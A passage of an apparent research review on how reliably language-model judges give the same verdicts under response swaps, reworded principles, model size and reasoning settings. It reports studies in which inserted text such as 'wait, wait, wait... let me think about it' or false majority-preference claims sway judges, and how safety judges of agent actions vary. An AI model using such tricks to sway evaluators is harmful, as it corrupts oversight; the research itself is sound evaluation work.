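Larger Qwen3 judges also look more consistent before the subtraction. On preference, the 8B, 14B and 32B judges gave the same verdict under both wordings 77%, 87% and 95% of the time, and agreement also rose with size on the other three tasks. But agreement between identical reruns rose almost as much on preference, from 83% to 91% to nearly 100%. The larger Qwen3 judges held their verdicts better mainly because they were less noisy. Some of that noise came from bad formatting. The 8B judge gave unusable answers on 11% of preference calls and the 32B judge on none, and the benchmark counts an unusable answer as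 a disagreement.

Lower noise can make a judge look more sensitive to wording after the subtraction. Suppose one wording gives a margin of 0.6 and another gives 0.2, with no position bias. At a noise level of 1, verdicts under the two wordings disagree 49% of the time, but the wording accounts for only 1 percentage point of that. At a noise level of 0.25, they disagree 34% of the time, and the wording accounts for 5 points. Coherence shows a similar pattern. Raw agreement between wordings was higher for Qwen3 32B (70%) than for Qwen3 8B (56%), yet the 32B judge has the larger loss in the table.

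Noise is much less of a problem when comparing the 8B and 70B Llama judges, because both repeated their own verdicts at least 98% of the time on every task except relevance. The Llama results are therefore better evidence than the Qwen3 results that a larger judge's verdicts can depend less on wording.

### Rewording a written policy

A judge applying a principle has more text to interpret than one asked which response is better. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave each judge a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then had it label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

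Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that should not change its meaning. One changed the sentence structure, another replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", and the third moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of obligations, the exceptions and who has to prove what. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three annotators found no change on any point.

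The table gives the share of verdicts that changed between identical runs, the extra share that changed with these rewrites, and the sum of the two.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra change from rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 5.5% |

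GPT-5.6 Sol was the only frontier-scale judge, and rewording the policy had no measurable effect on its verdicts beyond the variation between reruns. Its verdicts did depend on the policy, since 59% of them changed, all from unsafe to safe, when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

This suggests that larger judges may hold their verdicts better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The nearest comparison is GPT-5.4-mini, which comes from an earlier generation and whose extra change of 1.1% was too small to distinguish from zero. Haiku 4.5, one of the small judges, changed fewer verdicts in total than GPT-5.6 Sol because its reruns were more consistent. The ranking also depends on the policy, since GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the small judges to rewordings of the first policy but the most sensitive to rewordings of the second.

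Weng and colleagues say that the frontier judge still fails in one way, because 31% of its changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning they came on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. This is weak evidence, because random changes could produce a similar share. Three of the five rewrites in the full experiment were equivalent (the other two deliberately changed the emphasis), and half of the cases in the main sample were clear. If the frontier judge's sample had a similar mix, about 30% of random changes would count as "unreasonable". Rewording caused no extra changes overall, so rerun noise could explain nearly all of the "unreasonable" ones.

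The small judges' verdicts depended partly on where exceptions appeared. Moving the exceptions to the front, without removing any, changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4% of Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic's short principles mostly have no exceptions to move, so this problem matters more for long policies than for a sentence like "choose the less harmful answer".

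### Vaguer standards

No published experiment seems to vary the judge's size, the wording of its principle and the principle's vagueness together. The closest studies on vagueness compare models from different families, so they can't isolate the effect of size.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judges five wordings of each instruction. The judges scored one response at a time against standards that ranged from factual correctness to whether a reply was interesting. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when the judges got the same prompt repeatedly, but it averaged 0.40 across the five wordings.

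Judges were more stable on the concrete standards than on the vague ones. Average kappa was 0.69 for whether the evidence supported an answer and 0.47 for whether the answer was correct, compared with 0.39 for whether a reply was interesting and 0.26 for its overall quality. GPT-oss 120B scored 0.85 on correctness and 0.15 on interest, while Qwen3-VL, a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 0.20 and 0.36. A larger judge's advantage on factual questions may therefore not extend to vague ones, though comparing two models from different developers isn't enough to establish this.

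Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to the new wording. Under one instruction, the judge decides whether a response is "understandable", and under another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A convoluted answer that a patient reader can follow is understandable but not easy to comprehend. Human annotators rated the equivalence of the wordings at 76 out of 100 on average, which is consistent with differences like this one. Kappa can also be low when nearly every response deserves the same answer, even if the judges rarely change their verdicts.

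Subasic and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o agreed with the newer GPT-5.1, which was often on factual tasks (0.82) and seldom on summaries (0.25). They concluded that more powerful models do not solve the problem, but the comparison doesn't support this, because two judges can disagree about summaries while each gives the same verdict under every wording.

Smaller studies add little evidence on whether judge size matters. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI judges ten questions, twenty times under each of two prompts, and found that the majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference. On a very close question, the majority of twenty trials can also change by chance.

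Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests of about a dozen models at the Collective Intelligence Project. When classifying ambiguous items, models changed their answers nearly every time the prompt template or category order changed. Padolsey found biases in both small and large models but doesn't break the results down by size. Models from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano, tended to have similar biases, which suggests that shared training may matter more than size.

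Feng and colleagues report a more reassuring result for Qwen3 4B, which was about equally inconsistent overall under different prompts. But it could still have given different verdicts on many individual pairs when the prompt changed.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over several wordings can hide whether the wording affects them. A judge that chooses X half of the time under every wording has the same average as one that nearly always chooses X under half of the wordings and Y under the rest, but only the second is sensitive to wording. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) therefore measured consistency across question forms separately from average uncertainty. It asked models to choose between two actions in moral scenarios, so it tested their own moral choices and not their reading of a supplied principle. The same two measurements would be useful for judges applying a vague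 principle.

### Which reading does the judge adopt?

Judges can also disagree about a principle even when its wording stays the same. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models then judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

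For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most often on two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about showing a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", with at least one judge dissenting more than 85% of the time on each. The judges ranged from 27 to 70 billion parameters and came from three developers, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger judges read the rules more alike.

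To find out how each judge read the rules, He and colleagues asked it to apply every rule narrowly, then broadly, and compared both verdicts with its verdict without instructions. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but how strongly they did so varied by judge and by rule. For instance, most judges read the rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly and the rule about existential risks broadly. Telling all five to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced their disagreement.

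He and colleagues then tried to rewrite the rules so that different methods of interpretation would lead to the same verdict. They used a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it 12 interpretive methods adapted from law. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all 12 methods lead to the same verdict. One original rule required a response to "respect everyone's privacy", along with their property, reputation and other interests. Changing "respect" to "not infringe upon" cut the average entropy from 0.345 to 0.096. For a rule about torture and slavery, changing "discourage and oppose" to "not promote or condone" cut the average from 0.265 to 0.027.

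These small edits change what a response has to do. A soup recipe neither promotes nor discourages torture, so it clearly passes the new rule, but its verdict under the old rule depends on whether the judge thinks the rule applies to recipes. Much of the improvement probably comes from cases like this, where the new wording makes compliance easy. He and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the torture rule shifted, although most of their annotators did not consider the shift substantial. A developer who edits a principle until judges agree may therefore end up with a weaker principle.

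A judge may also interpret a principle differently from one pair to the next. In the SAGE experiment where the judge wrote its criteria once per question and reused them, order instability fell by 16.1% and ranking contradictions fell by 11.0%. The second measure counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all the verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

A judge that changes its criteria between comparisons can contradict itself even if each verdict is reasonable. Suppose it compares three refusals under "choose the less harmful answer". It prefers A to B because A warns about legal trouble, B to C because B sounds less preachy, and C to A because C gives away fewer details. No ranking fits all three verdicts. A judge that weighed the same criteria in the same way each time could not produce this cycle.

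Feng and colleagues call this behaviour "situational preference", and the improvement from fixed criteria supports their explanation. But writing the criteria also makes the judge analyse the question before comparing any answers, which might help by itself. Having the judge write new criteria for every pair would separate the two effects. Most of the inconsistency remained even with fixed criteria, perhaps because criteria can be vague too. For example, a judge told to check whether a refusal is "respectful" still has to decide whether a legal warning is respectful.

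A judge that uses fixed criteria for each question may still change its verdicts when the principle is reworded. If the new wording leads it to write different criteria, its verdicts on every pair for that question may shift together. They would still be consistent with each other, so swapping the order of the responses or checking for ranking contradictions would not detect the change.

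## Does reasoning before the verdict make a judge steadier?

A judge that writes down its criteria for a question, then applies them to every pair of answers, gives more consistent verdicts. Reasoning models might also be more consistent, because they analyse each pair at length without being told to. But they start afresh on every pair and could choose different criteria when the responses are swapped. The cleanest test is to compare the same model's verdicts with reasoning on and off.

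### The same judge with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with their built-in thinking mode on and off, using the same weights and prompt. The judges compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better.

The 4B judge kept its verdict after an order swap 83.4% of the time without thinking and 91.3% with it, so thinking cut the flip rate roughly in half. The table shows consistency by question type, along with the judge's accuracy over both orders.

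| Type of question | Same verdict after swap, no thinking | Same verdict after swap, thinking | Correct, no thinking | Correct, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 72.8% | 80.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the average improvement comes from the Reasoning questions, which cover maths and code. A highly accurate judge must also be consistent on these questions, because each flip produces one right verdict and one wrong one. A judge that is right 96% of the time over both orders can therefore flip on at most 8% of pairs.

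A vague principle may leave no correct answer for reasoning to find, so the other three rows are a better guide. Average consistency on those rose from 85.7% to 89.6% with thinking. Chat Hard is probably the most similar to judging close pairs, because its responses often differ in subtle ways. Thinking helped there, but the judge still flipped its verdict on one pair in five.

Jayarao and colleagues ran the judges at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 and didn't subtract the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, so some of the improvement may be a drop in random variation.

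Their main result, an average consistency of about 91% with thinking and 85% without, covers order swaps and five other tests. In those five, the researchers told the judge that 90% of people preferred one response, named a response's supposed author, gave the author a demographic identity, added an irrelevant sentence, or had another model pad out the worse response. Thinking raised average consistency on all five tests, though not on every type of question. On Chat Hard, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking than without.

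Thinking helped the smallest judge much less on difficult questions. The 0.6B judge's accuracy rose from 64% to 83% on Chat and from 52% to 70% on Reasoning, but with thinking it still scored only 47% on Chat Hard and 48% on Safety. A judge that always chose the first response would score 50%, because every pair appears in both orders. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a certain level of ability to give reliable verdicts, and that thinking doesn't make up for a lack of it.

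Thinking improved accuracy on Safety only slightly even for the larger judges, by 0.1 points for the 1.7B judge and 3.5 points for the 4B judge. A written rubric without thinking helped them far more, raising the 1.7B judge's accuracy from 72% to 84% and the 4B judge's from 84% to 95%, though it made the 0.6B judge slightly worse. The rubric described what a good refusal contains and included a warning against refusing harmless requests. This suggests that making a vague standard more explicit can help more than thinking about it for longer. The comparison somewhat favours the rubrics, because Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate one for each part of the benchmark, which may have revealed to the judge what that part rewards.

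Just prompting a model to reason has a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in each of four positions in turn and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Adding "Let's think step by step" shrank the gap for six of eight models, including from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3 235B. The gap stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and grew from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, although turning on V3.2's built-in thinking mode reduced its bias. These questions have correct answers, so they are more like those in RewardBench's Reasoning category than judgements about harm. Step-by-step prompting also lowered the average inconsistency of the seven judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*.

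### Turning the reasoning up

Many judges already reason, so a developer may care more about whether additional reasoning helps. Feng and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with three reasoning settings. On SAGE's hard set, the model's instability was 0.427 at the low setting, 0.413 at medium and 0.416 at high.

The paper says that deeper reasoning generally leads to better performance, but elsewhere it more accurately calls the improvement minor. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high reduced instability by less than 3%, and medium did marginally better than high. Scores for two Qwen3 judges typically varied by about 0.002 between repeated runs. If gpt-oss-120b's scores vary as little, the improvement from low to medium is probably real, but the difference between medium and high could easily be due to chance.

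The same model improved to 0.358 when it applied fixed criteria to every pair, a gain about five times the largest from a higher reasoning setting. This is perhaps because a judge that reasons more about one pair still has no record of the criteria it used for the previous one.

This experiment never switched reasoning off. Even at the low setting, gpt-oss-120b could reason before answering, and the prompt asked every judge to explain its verdict first. The results are compatible with the much larger effect in Qwen3 4B if most of the benefit comes from doing some reasoning rather than none. The two experiments can't establish that, because they used different models and different pairs.

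### Reasoning models and their ordinary relatives

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a fairly close match for comparing a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary one. Both have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model using reinforcement learning. That training could also affect R1's verdicts in ways other than through its reasoning.

On SAGE, the May 2025 version of R1 was steadier than the March 2025 version of V3. Its instability was 0.115 compared with V3's 0.157 on the easy set, and 0.396 compared with 0.467 on the hard set. Results on the hard set varied widely by question type.

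| Type of question, hard set | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.490 | 0.276 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 0.533 | 0.434 |
| Factuality | 0.455 | 0.410 |
| Precise instructions | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| Safety | 0.403 | 0.398 |

Mathematics accounts for more than half of the gap, as it did for Qwen3. On safety questions, the two judges were almost equally unstable. R1 was steadier on safety in the easy set (0.124 against 0.173), so its training seems to have helped when the answers differed clearly but not when they differed slightly. The safety questions are the part of SAGE closest to applying a principle about harm, although the judges were choosing the better answer overall.

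V3 also explained its verdicts, so the comparison is between trained reasoning and a prompted explanation. Explaining may even have made V3 less steady on close pairs, because it became steadier than R1 on the hard set when Feng and colleagues told it to answer without an explanation.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, April 2025) compared R1 and V3 on four sets of preference pairs, with the better response placed first in one condition and second in another. The table shows how often each judge picked the better response.

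| Preference pairs | V3, better response first | V3, better response second | R1, better response first | R1, better response second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

Both judges favour the second response, but R1 does so much less. Moving the better response from first to second raises V3's accuracy by 35 points on average and R1's by 11. R1 fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models have a notable preference for later answers, but reasoning training is unlikely to be the cause, because V3's preference is about three times as strong.

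Wang and colleagues' other evidence fits this reading. When they inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, verdicts shifted towards the later one. They call this "superficial reflection bias" and suggest that reasoning models treat whatever comes first as preliminary thinking and whatever comes last as the conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern, which they attribute to training data shared by the DeepSeek models.

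R1 was almost certainly steadier than V3 on Emerton-DPO. R1's smaller net preference doesn't prove that it flips less, but the accuracies limit how many flips were possible. On this set, V3 must have changed its verdict on between 54% and 68% of pairs, and R1 on between 25% and 55%. On the other three sets, the possible ranges overlap too much to tell which judge was steadier.

Wang and colleagues also report a "robustness rate", the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the positions changed, and by this measure R1 is no steadier than V3. However, some of V3's rates can't be right. On Orca-DPO, its accuracy rose from 74% with the original positions to 91% with the better response second. At least 17% of its verdicts must have changed, yet the reported rate implies only 8% did. The accuracies are therefore more reliable evidence.

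R1's advantage was clearer on factual questions with ten options. When the correct answer to a chemistry question moved from first to last, V3's accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, while R1's fell only from 92% to 91%. On maths questions, R1 gave the same answer 99% of the time after such a move.

The results are less clear for a second pair of models in the study. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 70B was 25 points more accurate when the better response came first. A reasoning version of the same model, trained on R1's output, had a smaller bias in the opposite direction: it was 11 points more accurate when the better response came second. On Orca-DPO, both versions favoured the first response only slightly, and the reasoning version was no less biased.

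Reasoning training also made judges somewhat harder to sway with a false claim that most people preferred the worse response. Averaged over the four sets of preference pairs, R1 kept 77% of its verdicts and V3 kept 67%. Of the two Llama models, the one with reasoning kept 67% and the one without kept 61%. But model family mattered more than reasoning on this test, since GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, kept 90%.

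### Training a judge to reason

R1's developers trained it to solve problems in general. Other developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason specifically about which response is better, which might be expected to help more. JudgeLRM is one such judge, built from the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Feng and colleagues compared its instability on SAGE with that of the original Qwen models and the M-Prometheus versions of them, which were trained on 480,000 evaluation examples.

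| Size and question set | Original Qwen2.5 | JudgeLRM | M-Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, easy set | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.245 |
| 3B, hard set | 0.687 | 0.757 | 0.490 |
| 7B, easy set | 0.429 | 0.369 | 0.213 |
| 7B, hard set | 0.815 | 0.643 | 0.528 |

JudgeLRM's training made the 7B model steadier on both sets but made the 3B model less steady on the hard set. M-Prometheus was steadier than JudgeLRM in all four comparisons.

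The 3B version did worst on hard questions about staying on topic and about factual accuracy, where its instability was 0.930 and 0.909. Randomness can't explain figures this high, because a judge that picked at random between the first response, the second and a tie would contradict itself on only about two-thirds of pairs. To exceed 90%, the 3B judge must be choosing the same position nearly every time. The training seems to have left it with a strong preference for one position and little ability to tell the responses apart.

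JudgeLRM's poor results may have more to do with its training data than with reasoning. In one training example, which asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea, the answer "no" scores 2 out of 10 and a long jumble of unrelated questions scores 4. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 7B model reasoned its way past errors like this while the 3B model learned them. That is plausible, but two models are too few to show it, and JudgeLRM and M-Prometheus differ in both training data and method. A fairer test would train the same model on the same comparisons, with and without reasoning before the verdict.

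### Questions about values

Most of these tests involve facts, calculations or general quality, but *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested moral questions. Five recent models judged 100 scenarios, from trolley problems to autonomous weapons, with thinking on and off. Each model answered every question three times in each mode, and the study used the majority verdict. The models judged one action at a time without a written principle, so the study measures their own moral verdicts, not how they apply someone else's standard.

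Thinking hardly changed how much the five models agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. Madur also looked separately at the 21 scenarios where at least one model had disagreed with the others in instant mode, and found that alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking. The uncertainty range for that difference, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero.

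Madur's choice of scenarios also exaggerates the effect. The 21 disputed scenarios started with low agreement by definition, while the other 79 started with perfect agreement, which could only fall. In four of those 79, one model ended up disagreeing with the other four. Five models make ten pairs, which gives 1,000 pairwise comparisons across the 100 scenarios. Thinking added about 27 agreements on the disputed scenarios and removed 16 on the rest, a net gain of roughly one percentage point.

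Agreement between models is also different from steadiness, which two smaller parts of the study test directly.

In the first, ten scenarios each came in three versions that varied a detail such as a person's race, religion or occupation. With thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on one scenario instead of three, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 on one instead of two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one. Madur describes this as a substantial reduction, and no model got worse, but the total fell from nine inconsistent results to five. Some of these details could also be morally relevant. A person's criminal history, unlike their race, might reasonably change a verdict.

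The second part tested paraphrase sensitivity with ten scenarios, each worded two ways. With thinking, the five models gave the same verdict under both wordings in 46 of 50 cases, down slightly from 48 without it. Claude and DeepSeek each dropped from ten to nine, and the other three models didn't change. Ten scenarios are too few to show that thinking increases paraphrase sensitivity, but they give no sign that it reduces it. The models were already so consistent that there was little to improve, and the wordings were close in meaning, so the test doesn't show what thinking does when a principle is rewritten more freely.

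The models also differed widely in how much they reasoned in thinking mode. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question, about a sentence or two, while GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 532, DeepSeek 912 and Qwen3.5 2,639. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts between instant and thinking modes, at 9% for Qwen3.5 and 8% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Claude. Gemini also changed only 1%, but its instant mode still included minimal thinking. Some changes are probably noise, since up to 7% of a model's verdicts varied between identical calls in the same mode. Because Claude reasoned so briefly, its near-identical verdicts are very weak evidence of what would happen if it reasoned as long as Qwen3.5.

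## When does longer reasoning make verdicts less steady?

The two models that reasoned longest in Madur's study also changed the most verdicts. Long reasoning might make verdicts less steady, or difficult questions might cause both the longer reasoning and the changed verdicts. These explanations are hard to separate because researchers can count the tokens a model uses on a question but can't fully control the number.

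The most detailed evidence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They put each question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, not position bias. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around the average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when all of its error comes from variance.

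### Error-incoherence is not the same as unsteadiness

A model can have high error-incoherence and still rarely change its answer. Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the correct one with probability p. Under the Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues tried, the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). They add up to 2(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance's share of that total, is p. Two reruns disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals the variance and is small when p is near 1.

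| Chance of the correct answer | Total error | Error-incoherence | Disagreement between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

When the model improves from 10% to 90% correct, its total error falls by almost 90% and its error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that error, rises ninefold. Its reruns disagree exactly as often at 90% correct as at 10%, because rerun stability depends on the amount of variance rather than its share. A rise in error-incoherence is therefore clear evidence of less steady answers only if total error didn't fall at the same time.

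Hägele and colleagues used an error measure based on cross-entropy for their main results, but found similar patterns with the Brier score. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning on. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective.

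Each question got at least 30 samples. On GPQA and MMLU, these were three samples for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as random variation between reruns. No task involved comparing two responses.

### Long runs and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, rose with reasoning length in every setting where they could measure it. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell. If total error and variance's share of it both rise, variance must rise as well, so the models were less steady on the questions that drew longer reasoning. But the researchers acknowledge that these questions also tended to be harder.

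The researchers found a similar pattern when they made the safety questions open-ended. Because these questions have no correct answer from which to measure bias, they converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. Variation correlated strongly with reasoning length. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. Such a question, like a vague principle, allows several reasonable answers. But the measure also picks up differences in wording, so two responses that take the same position can count as different.

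Comparing samples within each question controls for difficulty. Hägele and colleagues split a model's samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer samples had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split samples by the number of actions the model took.

Because accuracy is similar in the short and long samples, higher error-incoherence in the long ones means that reruns disagree more often. For example, a model might face two questions with two options each. In short samples, it answers the first correctly 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. In long samples, it answers them correctly 70% and 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 50% in both groups, but error-incoherence and disagreement between reruns both rise from 0.18 to 0.42. If judges behave the same way, an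 unusually long run on a pair is a sign that another run might reach the opposite verdict.

Larger reasoning budgets had the opposite effect on GPQA, improving accuracy and slightly lowering error-incoherence (variance's share of total error) for every model except Sonnet 4. Answers become steadier when total error and that share both fall. The budget effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short samples.

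These results are compatible because an experimenter sets the budget before a run starts, while the length depends partly on what happens during the run. A model that reaches a contradiction halfway through will often keep writing, so the long runs include many in which the answer was already in doubt. Longer runs can therefore give less steady verdicts even though the extra reasoning may not be the cause. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps by giving the model more opportunity to backtrack and correct mistakes, but they can't check this because the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

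Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers conclude that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, which is correct under their definition of incoherence as variance's share of total error. But this doesn't mean that larger models change their answers more often. On the hardest questions, total error fell with size, and bias fell faster than variance, so variance's share of the error rose. Size also mattered less than reasoning length. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same incoherence on questions that drew reasoning of similar length.

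### What makes a model reason for longer?

Ambiguity may be one cause of both long reasoning and unsteady verdicts. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was given another. One item was about how likely traffic was to be worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items.

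Gemini 3 reasoned longer about items on which people's ratings varied more (correlation 0.50), and the correlation was at least 0.30 for most of the other models. Reasoning length was less closely related to how long people took to answer, with a correlation no higher than 0.25 for any model. It therefore seems to be a better indicator of how open a question is than of how much effort a person needs to answer it.

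Even with long reasoning, Gemini 3's ratings varied less on every item, across 30 samples, than the human ratings did. Kamath and colleagues also raised the models' reasoning effort on 30 of the items and found no statistically significant change in any median rating. This is mild evidence that extra reasoning doesn't shift verdicts, but the ratings could have spread out even if the medians stayed the same.

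A model may also reason for longer because its conclusion conflicts with its first impression. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models questions on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition maths. Each model answered every question 64 times without reasoning, then once with its normal reasoning. Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the quick guesses were furthest from the reasoned answer than on the other half.

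Dang and colleagues argue that difficulty doesn't explain this, because the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether or not it conflicted with their guesses. The extra length came from rechecking that answer. Time to a first answer is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a question can be quick to answer but hard to verify.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. When they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model had reached a first answer, the remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 53%, while accuracy fell only slightly and sometimes rose. The model also reasoned for longer after they trained it to have a wrong first impression, and more briefly after they trained it to have a correct one.

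These experiments show that a conflicting first impression can cause long reasoning, but they don't test whether long reasoning makes the answer less steady. A judge's first impression might often be its default. Suppose the default favours X by 0.5 and the principle favours Y by 0.6. Y then leads by only 0.1, so a little noise or position bias can change the verdict. The conflict would cause both the long reasoning and the unsteady verdict, even if the reasoning itself didn't make the verdict less steady.

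*Value Leakage* (2026) shows how a correlation with reasoning length can mislead. It tested whether models' values affect their numerical estimates when a number on one side of a threshold would be bad news. In most models, longer reasoning went with less bias, and for Claude Opus 4.7 this was true on eight of nine questions. The paper warns against reading this correlation as a benefit of longer reasoning, because the models also reasoned for longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. They apparently checked unwelcome first answers more than welcome ones.

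Other studies find a correlation in the opposite direction. In *BiasTrace* (2026), longer reasoning by Qwen3 models was associated with more biased outputs. Reasoning that the study labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest, and the label predicted bias even after controlling for length. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers on tests of social bias, but the correlations were weak (−0.15 to −0.23), so length accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in correctness. If length mainly reflects what happens during a run, its correlation with bias would be expected to differ between tasks.

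### Asking for more reasoning

An experiment that varies the reasoning budget avoids most of these problems, provided the model actually reasons more when asked to. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, checked this across 12,350 calls to seven models from four families. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the four reasoning models used on average at each requested limit.

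| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The requested token limit worked as a real limit only for Claude, which never came close to the larger ones. The service relaying requests to GPT-5.1 converted each limit into an effort level, and the three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when asked not to, and 79% of R1's calls exceeded the 1,024-token limit. A study that recorded only the requested budgets would have compared several settings that barely differed. When a higher budget has little effect, as in some of the experiments above, it may be because the model reasoned little more than before.

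Kraishan used 30 management scenarios, each in two versions with the same relevant information. One version added something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an arbitrary number or a description of the outcome as a loss instead of a gain. Each model answered each version ten times on a numbered scale, and Kraishan measured the size of the bias as the distance between the two average answers. This is more like testing paraphrase sensitivity than swapping the order of the options.

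More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias in any model. For Claude, doubling the reasoning tokens changed it by 0.003 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, which was indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning models did slightly worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four families, by 0.031 on average, but the uncertainty range of −0.010 to 0.074 includes zero.

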